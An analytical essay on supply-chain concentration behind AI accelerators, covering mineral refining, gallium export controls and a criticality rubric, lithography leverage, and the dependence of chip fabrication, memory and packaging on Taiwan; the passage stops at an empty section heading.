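Suppose an accelerator costs $5,000 to make and contains 50 cents' worth of some metal, so that the metal's share of the cost, θ, is 0.0001. Even if the metal's price rises twentyfold and the manufacturer uses as much of it as before, each accelerator costs only $9.50 more to make, an increase of 0.19%.

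A factory that makes 100,000 of these accelerators a year spends $50,000 on the metal. But if the supply stops and the factory has no stock or substitute, it loses output that would have cost $500 million to make, or $10,000 for each dollar's worth of missing metal. That ratio is 1 ÷ θ, so the smaller an input's share of the cost, the more production depends on each dollar's worth of it.

The same arithmetic also gives some reason for reassurance, which Akimitsu doesn't develop. Ten years' supply of the metal would cost the factory $500,000 at the normal price. If the metal keeps well and the factory knows it needs the metal, a stockpile is an easy project-level remedy. Chipmakers could also outbid almost everyone else in a partial shortage, because the higher price would barely affect them. The danger is greatest when supply is almost completely cut off and buyers have not prepared.

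Akimitsu notes that electricity is the largest operating cost of running a model, so a higher electricity price does reach the user. Electricity is still a small part of the total cost once hardware is included.

### From the ground to the refinery

For minerals, Akimitsu calculates the HHI by country at up to three stages. Reserves are the deposits that companies could profitably extract at current prices with current technology.

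| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | no figure |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The concentration score rises at every stage for every mineral. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths, and produces almost none of either. Gallium and silicon have no reserve figures because their sources are common. Gallium is a trace element in aluminium ore, and silicon comes from quartz.

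This affects which remedies are possible. If a country dominates a mineral because it built the refineries, others could build refineries too, whereas if it had all the ore, they could only stockpile, recycle or look for substitutes. Akimitsu argues that private companies won't build refineries without help. A new refinery needs a guaranteed supply of ore and guaranteed buyers, and the established producer can sell below cost until the newcomer fails. A government could respond by promising to buy the output or setting a minimum price.

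Making a material instead of mining it may only move the concentration from mining to manufacturing. Manufacturers can produce synthetic graphite from petroleum coke, but the process needs a lot of cheap electricity. China makes 91 to 94% of battery-grade synthetic graphite, compared with 78% of mined graphite.

The evidence is weaker than Akimitsu suggests for the claim that the concentration was built and that policy can therefore change it. Four of the five minerals already score above 1,800 in the ground, so geology accounts for part of the concentration. The four minerals with refining figures are mainly inputs to data centres and their power supply. The minerals that go into the chips themselves (gallium, silicon and tungsten) have no separate refining score to compare with mining.

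Concentration can be hard to undo even when people created it. Lithography doesn't depend on geological deposits, yet it has the highest score in the table. Akimitsu accepts that supply can't be rebuilt soon for cobalt ore, rare-earth processing or tungsten, and recommends stockpiling them. A new mine typically takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production.

### Firms or countries

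Akimitsu also measures concentration in the supply of frontier models, using the research group Epoch AI's record of which organisations released them. The result depends heavily on whether the analyst counts organisations or countries. The score by organisation was about 490 in 2025, roughly what twenty developers of equal size would produce. The score by country was much higher, rising from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026.

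A market can score low on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by company but high by country, because the index sums the squares of market shares. If twenty developers each have 5% of the market, with ten in one country and ten in another, the score is 20 × 5² = 500 by company and 2 × 50² = 5,000 by country. Grouping suppliers by country never lowers the score, because for any two shares a and b, (a + b)² is never less than a² + b².

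The score of 5,539 is sensitive to small changes because it rests on only 23 models. It matches a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries. If two of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the score would be 4,934. For the whole of 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, which gives a score of about 4,040. That score is the fairer one to compare with the 490, and it is still more than eight times as high.

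The choice of unit also accounts for part of the rise in concentration along the supply chain. Akimitsu counts companies near the user and countries at the mineral end. If countries were counted throughout, use on OpenRouter would score about 5,400, because Chinese models account for 66% of it and American ones for 33%. Cloud would score about 5,500, because the American companies that Haranas lists with at least 2% of the market together hold 74% of it. Scores would therefore start at roughly 5,400, and the rise to gallium would be much smaller.

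Counting countries for a metal and companies for a cloud service can be reasonable, because the right unit depends on the threat. Buyers who fear that a factory will burn down or a company will fail should count companies, while those who fear an export ban should count the governments that could impose one. According to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), the index was invented to measure the power of nations, and economists applied it to firms only later.

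Concentration by company and concentration by country can move in opposite directions. When Samsung took market share from SK hynix in 2026, the memory market became less concentrated by company. But both companies are South Korean, and their combined share rose from 79% in late 2025 to 83%, which raised the country concentration score from 6,682 to about 7,200. Buyers became slightly more exposed to a crisis in South Korea, even though a failure at SK hynix would affect them slightly less.

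Counting companies can also hide their dependence on a shared supplier. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that models from different developers may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

### Concentration and power

A state can hold a large share of a market without having much power over buyers. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant state's leverage depends on how easily its target can find an alternative, and that this leverage grows much faster than market share as control nears 100%. A state with 95% of a market leaves its target almost no choice, but if its share falls to 85%, the target has a real alternative and the state's leverage drops sharply. The HHI falls much less sharply, from at least 9,025 to at least 7,225, and US agencies would call both markets highly concentrated.

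This reasoning suggests that the 10% of advanced packaging outside the leading firm could protect a medium-sized country. For physical inputs, though, spare capacity matters at least as much as market share. Clayton and colleagues draw their main examples from finance, where a small payment system can take on new users fairly cheaply, but a factory running at full capacity can't do the same. LaPedus reports that the makers of high-bandwidth memory appeared to be sold out for 2026, so a second supplier might have had nothing to sell to a newcomer.

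Lithography offers a direct test because only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, which gives that market the highest possible concentration score. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed senior former US and Dutch officials about the talks of 2022 to 2024, in which Washington pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of lithography machines to China. In theory, the Dutch government could have threatened to withhold ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. The United States could have used a rule that extends its export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, which one former American official described as a "pistol on the table". None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back.

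Dylan attributes this to ASML's own dependence on the United States. Its machines need a light source built in San Diego and chips designed with American software. To have real leverage, a country must control something the other side can't easily replace, lose less from a cut-off than the other side, and be able to withstand retaliation. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

This evidence is limited because former officials may understate the pressure they felt, and the talks concerned an older type of machine, for which ASML has a competitor. The Biden administration also wanted to avoid coercing allies, whatever their leverage. Still, the case shows that power depends on the two countries involved, which a single market score can't capture. The monopoly gave the Netherlands little leverage over the United States, yet export controls have kept ASML's most advanced machines out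 of China since 2019.

### What competition law can't reach

Akimitsu concludes that the most concentrated layers are a matter for export controls, industrial policy and the diversification of supply. Competition authorities can review domestic mergers between cloud companies or model developers, but they can't create a second maker of advanced lithography machines or order a foreign state to share its refineries.

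The point about creating suppliers is correct, but competition law applies further up the chain than the claim implies. Nvidia, the dominant seller of accelerators, is American. A merger also helped produce the lithography monopoly. As Dylan recounts, ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, in 2001 and became the only lithography firm with access to the key US patents. Competition law can't undo that position now, but a merger review at the time might have preserved a second potential supplier.

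Export controls don't directly relieve a country's shortages, because they restrict what it sells. They may give it bargaining power, as China's licensing of gallium exports does, but they also encourage buyers to find alternatives. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to American chip controls by spending more on research at home.

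Industrial policy can add supply, and Akimitsu cites evidence that temporary support sometimes creates lasting industries. South Korea's subsidies for heavy industry and chemicals produced gains that outlasted them by decades. ASML is arguably another example, since Dylan reports that government subsidies covered around half of its research budget in its early years. These cases also show that the process takes a long time, and a government can't tell from them whether it could build a rival supplier before its stocks ran out.

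Reducing a dominant supplier's leverage may not require a full-sized rival. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* estimates that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs. If a supplier's leverage falls quickly once its market share drops below 95%, a modest second source of a refined metal could be worth far more than its own share suggests, as long as it kept some spare capacity. This approach is most promising for gallium, which existing alumina refineries could recover by adding equipment. Lithography has no equally modest option. According to Dylan, estimates of the cost of developing extreme-ultraviolet machines run to tens of billions of dollars, and a newcomer would have to spend much of that before selling its first machine.

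## Gallium: a near-monopoly rated only medium in criticality

China produces about 99% of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in radar, lasers and power electronics. In December 2024 it banned all gallium sales to the United States. Gallium production is close to the maximum on Akimitsu's concentration scale, but *Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026) rates American dependence on gallium as only medium in criticality, largely because American buyers kept finding supplies.

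### Four layers of questions

The rating comes from the Hoover Institution's four-layer rubric, which *Critical Conditions* sets out in full. Bromley and colleagues wrote it for American and allied officials who, they argue, have no shared method for deciding which dependencies to tackle first. Assessors rate each layer on a scale from low to high:

1. **Geographic mapping:** Which firms make the product, where are they, and who owns them? What tools, materials and patents do they need? Who uses the product, and how much goes to the military? A large civilian market is reassuring, because a government can draw on civilian stocks in an emergency.
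2. **Direct dependency:** Does a hostile state dominate production or lead the technology, and could it use that position for coercion or spying? How much would it lose in sales? How easily could the goods still arrive through neutral countries?
3. **Indirect dependency:** Could an adversary coerce, blockade or sabotage a friendly supplier? Might the supplier's government collapse or change sides? A security treaty with the United States lowers the rating substantially.
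4. **Adaptive capacity:** How quickly could buyers find other sources, change materials or live off stocks? Would new suppliers survive if the adversary started selling cheaply again? Would allies and neutral countries help?

Assessors presume at first that a dependency is of low or medium criticality, and no single layer is enough to justify a higher rating. If an adversary has already attempted a cut-off, Bromley and colleagues treat the result as the strongest evidence available, ahead of any projection. Gallium is a good test of the rubric because China has already tried to cut off its supply.

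### The metal and the controls

Most computer chips use silicon, but gallium compounds do some jobs better. Gallium nitride goes into military radars that steer their beams electronically, electronic-warfare equipment, 5G networks and vehicle chargers. *Gallium*, Schnebele's (2026) annual summary for the US Geological Survey, also lists high-performance computers and laser diodes among the uses of gallium compounds, and reports no effective substitutes in many military applications. Bromley and colleagues expect data centres to need more gallium nitride, which would put them in competition with defence buyers.

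China dominates gallium production more because of price than because of secret know-how. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing raw gallium between 2013 and 2016. Schnebele estimates that countries with idle plants could still make about 100,000 kg a year, roughly five times what American manufacturers report using. In 2025, China produced about 900,000 kg, while Japan and Russia, the only other producers, made about 9,000 kg between them.

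China tightened its controls on gallium exports in stages. It began requiring export licences in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. In January 2025 it restricted exports of extraction technology, and in May it began a coordinated campaign against smuggling. In November 2025 it suspended the ban on sales to the United States for a year but kept the licensing system.

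China lost very little from all this. Reported American consumption equals about 2% of Chinese output, and gallium is a minor sideline for the aluminium refineries that produce it. Bromley and colleagues therefore rate direct dependency as high.

### How American buyers coped

Schnebele's figures show what happened to American supply:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
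| Gallium metal imports (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports (kg) | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Reported gallium consumption (kg) | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Average import price of metal ($ per kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |

The ban was in force for most of 2025, yet metal imports more than doubled that year and reported consumption rose slightly. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, conclude that the controls raised prices but gave China no lasting leverage, which they attribute to a shift to suppliers in Canada, Japan and Germany. China's direct share of American metal imports fell from 53% in 2018–21 to 18% in 2021–24.

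Much of that shift probably changed the seller but not the source. The United States imported 25,000 kg of gallium in 2025, but only 9,000 kg of raw gallium was made outside China that year. At least 16,000 kg of the imports must therefore have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or Chinese metal that passed through another country. Germany supplied 16% of American imports in 2021–24, years after it had stopped making raw gallium. Bromley and colleagues name Belgium, Germany and Canada as countries through which Chinese gallium reached the United States.

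The steady consumption figure may also understate the harm. Wafer imports fell by 74% between 2022 and 2025, and the figure leaves out much of the gallium in imported wafers unless packaging made up most of their recorded weight. Gallium arsenide is about 48% gallium by weight, so the wafers imported in 2025 could have contained up to 53,000 kg of gallium, almost three times reported consumption.

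China's controls can't explain that whole fall. Wafer imports dropped by 62% in 2023, but licensing applied only in the last five months. If imports normally arrive evenly through the year, stopping them for five months would have cut the total by 42%. Kumar and Kotasthane also report that China supplied an average of 4.8% of American wafer imports in the two and a half years before the controls. Weak demand may explain some of the decline.

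Prices outside China rose far more than the American averages suggest. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2025) puts the price within China at $240 per kilogram in June 2023 and $420 in October 2024. European buyers were paying $850–900 by July 2025, according to Argus Media's *European Ga, Ge prices surge on supply squeeze* (2025). By 12 May 2026 they were paying $2,300–2,500, while the export price from China was $550–600, according to Argus Media's *Argus Non-Ferrous Markets* (2026). In an essay published that month, Bromley and colleagues put the international price surge at "150 percent or more", but Europeans were paying about ten times the Chinese price of June 2023.

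The European price of gallium more than doubled between July 2025 and May 2026, even though China suspended its ban on sales to the United States in November 2025. China's export licensing, which covers every foreign buyer, therefore seems to have affected supply outside China more than the ban on one country did.

Buyers could afford these prices because they need so little of the metal. At $2,400 per kilogram, a year's reported American consumption would cost about $46 million. The US Geological Survey has estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium, a related metal, would cost the American economy $3.4 billion. The gap between these figures fits Akimitsu's argument that the threat from a cheap input is lost supply.

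Bromley and colleagues found no public evidence that the controls had halted production of military equipment that uses gallium nitride. This does not show that production continued normally, since defence contractors have good reasons not to disclose shortages. A contractor could also keep producing from its stocks for a while, but the stocks that American users reported barely changed in 2025, ending the year at 3,400 kg, enough for about nine weeks.

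### How the scores become a rating

Bromley and colleagues also rate LOGINK, a Chinese shipping-data platform, and copper:

| Layer | Gallium | LOGINK | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic mapping | High | Medium-high | Low |
| Direct dependency | High | High | Low-medium |
| Indirect dependency | Low | High | Low-medium |
| Adaptive capacity | Medium | Low-medium | High |
| **Overall criticality** | **Medium, trending higher** | **High** | **Low** |

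A high score means more danger in every layer except adaptive capacity, where it means less.

Gallium's indirect dependency is low because the countries best placed to expand production are the United States and well-governed allies such as Japan, Australia, Canada and Greece. Its adaptive capacity is medium. Goods arriving through third countries, Japanese production, private stocks and chipmakers' high profit margins have given markets time to adapt, but China is closing the indirect routes, new Western plants are years from full scale, and producers outside China have 30–50% higher costs. Bromley and colleagues have no formula for combining the scores. They keep the overall rating at medium for now because markets adapted better than would be expected from China's share of production.

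LOGINK, a platform run by China's Ministry of Transport, has a high rating even though China has never weaponized it. It is free, has agreements with more than 24 foreign ports, and has had no large Western competitor since TradeLens closed in January 2023. Its data could show China where foreign cargo is going, including American military supplies that pass through commercial ports. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect.

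Bromley and colleagues call a platform like LOGINK a cross-domain enabler because it makes other dependencies easier to exploit. Chinese officials could use LOGINK's data to trace and then close the routes by which restricted gallium reaches the United States. A replacement platform might take five years to build. The main obstacle is that it would be useful only if many ports joined.

LOGINK's rating is hard to reconcile with the rule that evidence from real cut-offs counts most. Gallium's rating stayed at medium even though China restricted it for almost three years, whereas LOGINK is rated high on projections alone. Bromley and colleagues admit that the cost of leaving LOGINK in place is difficult to quantify. In their defence, spying is much less visible than an export ban, so the lack of a known attempt to spy through LOGINK is not very reassuring.

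Copper gets a low rating even though China refines about half of the world's supply. Refining counts as highly concentrated on Akimitsu's index, but many countries mine copper, and China must import partly processed ore to keep its smelters running. Most US imports of refined copper come from Chile, Canada and Mexico. Buyers can also use large commercial stocks, recycled metal and, for some wiring, aluminium. Bromley and colleagues advise the US government against stockpiling copper or investing in Chilean smelters, which would cost $1–3 billion each.

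### What would raise gallium to high

Bromley and colleagues list five events that would justify raising gallium's rating:

- China lets the suspension of its ban expire in November 2026 without renewing it.
- Evidence confirms that the routes through Belgium, Germany and Canada have closed.
- China extends its restrictions from the metal to wafers or manufactured products that contain it.
- Defence contractors report delays because of gallium shortages.
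- Developers outside China fail to bring an alternative extraction resin to pilot scale by 2028. Producers use this resin to recover gallium, and China controls about 90% of the supply.

China renewed the suspension three days before it was due to expire, so the first of these events has not happened. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the new suspension runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. It lasts only two months, while the original lasted a year. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) say this roughly matches the timing of the current trade truce between the two countries. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi presents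 the renewal as a sign of goodwill.

China's 2024 announcement banned sales to American military users and for military purposes, and it separately banned gallium sales to the United States in general. Both suspensions applied only to the general ban, so a radar manufacturer is in much the same legal position as in December 2024. It may, however, find more metal for sale from civilian dealers. The renewal is therefore a poor indicator of military supply, which is the main concern in the gallium assessment. Reports of contractor delays would be a better indicator, but they would come only after the harm had begun.

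Waiting for such signs would be risky if a medium rating meant doing nothing, because new extraction plants need three to five years to reach a useful scale. Bromley and colleagues recommend acting now, with three measures:

- A stockpile to cover a year of defence use would cost $50–100 million.
- Extraction plants in allied countries would cost $200–500 million.
- Research on alternative resins would cost $30–50 million.

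They describe all their cost estimates as indicative, and the stockpile figure looks high. At May's European price, $46 million would have bought enough metal for all reported American consumption, civilian and military. Storage would add to the cost, because the metal lasts only about a year and managers would have to keep replacing it.

### The case against calling everything critical

Bromley and colleagues argue that "if everything is critical, nothing is." Governments have limited money and staff, and voters will put up with only so many expensive security measures. A label applied to everything from AI to ship batteries doesn't help officials decide what to do first.

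A government that does too little about a dependency lets it deepen, which leaves the country open to coercion and makes a later remedy more expensive. Doing too much wastes public money, distorts markets and draws attention away from worse problems. It may also damage the alliances and innovation on which the country's security depends. The United States, for example, worried about the effects of cheap Chinese steel and ended up restricting steel and aluminium from Canada.

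Much of the information that governments receive about criticality is also biased. A company that wants a subsidy or protection from imports has an incentive to exaggerate the importance of its product, while foreign firms and governments that want to keep selling have an incentive to understate it. Officials who expect personal blame for a failed project may act only where political support is overwhelming, which is seldom where the danger is greatest. A shared rubric would give them a defensible reason to say that a particular dependency can wait.

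The rubric can't remove the bias entirely. Assessors need to know how long a new plant takes to build, what stocks exist and whether customers could use another material, and the firms seeking help often know this best. Bromley and colleagues want economists, industry experts and security officials to judge the firms' claims together. That should expose some exaggeration, but the result will depend on who takes part.

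They are especially critical of attempts to make everything at home. Trade barriers invite retaliation, and protected producers tend to need permanent subsidies. Countries that are neither American allies nor adversaries account for about a third of the world economy, and bringing some of them into production can weaken a monopoly more cheaply. This works less well where a neutral government can't enforce export controls or is easy to coerce.

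The rubric's scores don't include the probability of a loss, so they can't show whether the three gallium measures are worth their cost. The measures would cost $280–650 million in total. If they could prevent a $3.4 billion loss entirely, they would be worth the money if the chance of that loss were above 8% at the low end of the cost range, or 19% at the high end. The $3.4 billion includes losses from germanium, so the threshold for gallium alone would be higher. But the figure measures lost economic output, which captures little of the harm of delivering air-defence radars late.

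### How robust is "medium"?

The scores have no stated weights, so the same four judgements can produce different ratings. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, with the scale reversed for adaptive capacity, the simple averages are 2.25 for gallium, 2.75 for LOGINK and 1.25 for copper, which matches the published order. If assessors instead went by the worst layer, reasoning that an adversary needs only one severe weakness, they would rate gallium high. Bromley and colleagues reject that approach, saying that no single layer is sufficient, but they don't say how much adaptive capacity it takes to outweigh a near-monopoly.

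Two careful assessors could also score the layers differently. Bromley and colleagues give gallium a low score for indirect dependency, although they note that new producers in allied countries would rely on Chinese resin. Another assessor might rate it medium. China has also put pressure on Japan, which supplied 22% of American gallium metal imports in 2021–24. In February 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations, including Mitsubishi Materials, on an export watch list. If the second assessor also rated adaptive capacity as low, because much of the replacement metal was probably Chinese, gallium's average would rise to 2.75, the same as LOGINK's.

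Bromley and colleagues accept that the assessments are partly subjective and that allies will reach different answers, but they think a shared set of questions would show officials where they disagree. This is plausible, but they also suggest using AI to apply the rubric to tens of thousands of products. Before doing that, a government could have separate teams score the same products and check how often they agree.

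The heavy reliance on past adaptation is a more serious weakness. American buyers had stocks and leaky export controls to draw on in the first cut-off, and they might have neither in a second. The US Geological Survey reported that stocks outside China were already running down in October 2024, before the ban. China's campaign against smuggling suggests that it has also learned from its first attempt.

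New suppliers may not last either. Bromley and colleagues cite China's 2010 rare-earth restrictions against Japan as evidence that targets adapt, since Japan built other supply chains within several years. But in the gallium assessment, they cite rare earths to illustrate the risk that alternative suppliers fail once the dominant producer lifts its controls. If $575 per kilogram roughly covers a Chinese producer's costs, a competitor with costs 50% higher needs about $860. That competitor would make a large profit at May's European price but lose money if Chinese gallium became freely available again.

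Customers hesitate to protect new producers from this risk. The Greek company Metlen plans to reach a capacity of 50,000 kg a year by 2028, which it says would cover Europe's current demand. But Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports that European buyers have been reluctant to sign long contracts, and that an American technology company has bought about a quarter of the planned output. Recycling is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Argus Media's *Metallium advances US gallium recovery project* (2026) explains that finished products contain so little gallium that it is hard to recover on a large scale.

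Even so, Kumar and Kotasthane give a good reason to expect adaptation to continue if governments support it. Many countries know how to extract gallium and stopped because China sold it more cheaply, so high prices or a guaranteed minimum price can get them to resume production. They expect export controls to be more effective when other countries are far less able to make the product, as with advanced lithography machines, because no price will quickly produce another supplier.

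## Leading-edge chip fabrication, memory and packaging

Unlike gallium, the main parts of an AI accelerator can be made by very few companies, and none of those companies makes a whole accelerator alone. A typical accelerator combines an American design, a processor from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and the plant that makes the processor needs lithography machines from the Netherlands.

### From a design file to an accelerator

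An accelerator begins as a computer file. Engineers at Nvidia, which owns no factories, use specialised software to arrange the transistors, or microscopic switches, that make up a processor. A single chip in Nvidia's Blackwell series has 208 billion transistors, according to the newsletter writer EMC² (2026) in *The Chip of the Iceberg*.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then builds the processor on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. TSMC coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and an ASML machine projects part of the pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface and deposit new material. TSMC repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, which takes months, and then tests the chips.

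Memory makers stack thin memory chips and connect them with vertical wires. SK hynix, the largest of the three makers, agreed in 2024 to have TSMC produce the bottom layer of its next generation of stacks. Micron is an American company but makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan.

A packaging plant sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, then mounts the slab on a base that plugs into a circuit board. TSMC does most of this work as well. Other firms, many of them also Taiwanese, build the finished accelerators into servers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counts 150 partners in Taiwan for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia system that follows Blackwell.

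Because an accelerator needs all of its parts, the scarcest one determines how many a country can finish. If each accelerator uses one processor and eight stacks of memory, then

finished accelerators = min(processors, memory stacks ÷ 8, packaging capacity)

Suppose a country has 100,000 processors, 400,000 memory stacks and the capacity to package 30,000 accelerators. It can finish only 30,000 accelerators, and a second processor plant would not raise that number until packaging capacity grew.

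### How current the shares are

Of the shares below, the memory share comes from the Korea Herald's report, the fabrication share from the Dutch institute Clingendael, and the rest from Akimitsu.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | about 86% | 2025 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | 2025 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | over 90% | not stated |
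| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung | 83% | second quarter of 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% | 2025 |

The fabrication figure is the least certain. The often-quoted 92% for Taiwan is its share of advanced chipmaking capacity in 2019, from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. A 2024 study by the same organisations put the share at 69% in 2022, with the rest in South Korea. Both studies count chips from manufacturing generations below 10 nanometres as advanced, which includes many phone processors.

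An AI buyer mainly needs to know whether the plants outside Taiwan make accelerators it could use, and neither percentage shows this. So far the leading designers have mostly chosen TSMC. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, was meant as an alternative to buying other companies' processors, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make it.

### Reliance on Nvidia and reliance on Taiwan

Most buyers of accelerators depend on both Nvidia and Taiwan, but the two dependencies need different remedies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Urged to Diversify Chip Production as Nvidia Reliance Raises Risks* (2026) summarises a commentary in which JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council calls the United States "deeply dependent on one executive, one company and Taiwan". The executive, Jensen Huang, resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026 and returned 11 days later. His absence shook stock markets. *The Nvidia Controversy Should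 Put Corporations on High Alert* (Gonawela, 2026) treats the sudden loss of such an executive as a national security issue. But a company's board can prepare for that loss with an ordinary succession plan.

Dependence on Nvidia's products is harder to reduce because leaving its CUDA platform is costly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, attributes that cost to CUDA's nearly two decades of refinement and large libraries of ready-made code. Schnapper-Casteras wants Congress to fund open standards and tools for moving CUDA programs to other chips. This would be useful because other designs exist and the main obstacle is the cost of switching to them.

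Large customers are already paying for alternatives to Nvidia. OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip with Broadcom, and AMD sells a rival system called Helios. *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company* (Henriques, 2026) credits free enterprise with eroding Nvidia's position. Reliance on Nvidia therefore looks like an expensive project-level problem for a company of OpenAI's size. A small ministry can't design its own chip, but it can benefit from the competition.

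The same competition has done little to reduce the dependence on Taiwan. Helios relies on at least five companies based there, and AMD has announced more than $10 billion of investment in its Taiwanese suppliers. Clingendael notes that Nvidia announced a new headquarters in Taipei despite American pressure on companies to rely less on the island. Wanting lower prices or better chips gives companies good reason to switch designers, but not to leave the manufacturer that all the designers consider the best.

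### What a new plant takes

TSMC's project in Arizona shows how much money and time a new source requires, even for the company that leads the industry. In May 2020, TSMC announced a single plant with a budget of $12 billion and production due in 2024. In 2023 it postponed production to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement.

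By then TSMC was planning three plants for about $65 billion, or nearly $22 billion each, and the US government had agreed to contribute up to $6.6 billion. In March 2025 TSMC raised the plan to $165 billion for six plants, two packaging facilities and a research centre. The invented ministry's 4,000 accelerators would cost $120 million at an assumed $30,000 each, so one plant at the earlier average of nearly $22 billion would cost about 180 times as much as the ministry's whole order.

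After a chip plant is built, engineers must still adjust hundreds of steps until enough of the chips on each wafer work. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 to process and has room for 60 large processors. If 80% of them work, the plant gets 48 processors at about $417 each. If only 20% work, it gets 12 at about $1,667 each. The higher cost would be bearable in an emergency, but the same machines would also produce only a quarter as many processors.

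Each manufacturer's process has different rules for how small and how close together the parts of a circuit can be. A chip designer that moves from TSMC to Samsung or Intel must therefore redo much of the physical layout and test the new chip before selling it.

New plants also compete for the same equipment. Wherever they are built, they need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, and ASML can build only a limited number each year. If several governments reacted to a crisis by ordering plants at once, some would have to wait for machines.

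Existing manufacturers have little reason to keep spare plants ready, because demand for chips rises and falls sharply and an idle plant is very expensive. In *The Endless Chip War*, the chip researcher Rakesh Kumar (2026) says that manufacturers therefore expand cautiously, and that any disaster, conflict or trade dispute can cause a shortage. He lists shortages in 1994–95, 1998, 2000, 2011 and 2020–23. This history supports the argument that firms underinvest in resilience. The industry has recovered from every shortage so far, but none involved the loss of the leading producer.

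### What Arizona still sends to Asia

Nvidia says it already produces Blackwell wafers in volume in Arizona, but under 2025 arrangements the processors still had to go to Taiwan to be packaged into accelerators. Amkor, an American packaging company, began building a plant near Phoenix in October 2025 and expected to start production in early 2028. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, but it uses its own method, so a customer would have to adapt a design made for TSMC's method.

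If a blockade had cut off Taiwan at that stage, Arizona would have kept producing processors, but the United States would have had few places to package them. By the formula above, packaging would have set the limit. Brackett calls packaging a bottleneck for domestic production and wants Congress to explicitly direct subsidies to it.

The Arizona plants also started with older technology than the Taiwanese ones. The first plant makes chips of the 4-nanometre generation, which Blackwell uses, but Vera Rubin uses the newer 3-nanometre generation. TSMC had been making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan since late 2022 and planned to start making them in Arizona in 2027. Chips one generation old may be adequate for a hospital, but they are a handicap for a developer competing to train the best model.

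The Council on Foreign Relations reports that President Trump expects the United States to have 50% of chip manufacturing by 2029, but the Council thinks shortages of labour and water may prevent the new plants from making a difference soon enough. The 2024 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the trade association forecast that the United States would have 28% of advanced capacity in 2032. That may be too low, because the study came out before TSMC raised its planned US investment to $165 billion, but TSMC's extra plants will also take years to build.

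### A friendly supplier under threat

The dependency on Taiwan's chip plants is indirect because the threat to supply comes from China, not from Taiwan, which has no wish to cut off American or European buyers. China is less than 100 miles away, claims the island and has not ruled out force. An invasion could destroy the plants, and a blockade could stop them without damaging them because they need constant power and Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel.

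Taiwan's fuel supply also means that distant events could harm its chip plants even if no one targets Taiwan. When Iranian officials warned in 2026 that they might attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Geopolitical Tensions Highlight Need for Resilient AI Supply Chains* that disruption to shipping and energy would affect chip manufacturing.

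Estimates of the possible loss differ enormously because they measure different things:

- The 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association assumed that Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped work for a year. Makers of electronic devices would lose about $490 billion in revenue. If the stoppage became permanent, replacing the lost capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion.
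- Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war involving the United States would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in its first year. It put the loss from a blockade without a war at about 5% of world output.

Bloomberg's totals include damage to shipping, trade and financial markets, so most governments would still face large losses even if they had their own chip plants. The $490 billion figure better isolates the losses from chips, but it counts companies' sales instead of national output and predates the boom in generative AI. Neither figure measures what a country would lose if its AI systems stopped improving while another country's kept improving.

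The three-year estimate is more useful for deciding whether the dependency is strategic. Even buyers with six months of spare accelerators, a generous assumption, would face a gap of two and a half years. Hospitals and banks would keep their AI services at first, but the compute behind them would gradually shrink as accelerators broke down.

### Four ways to reduce the risk

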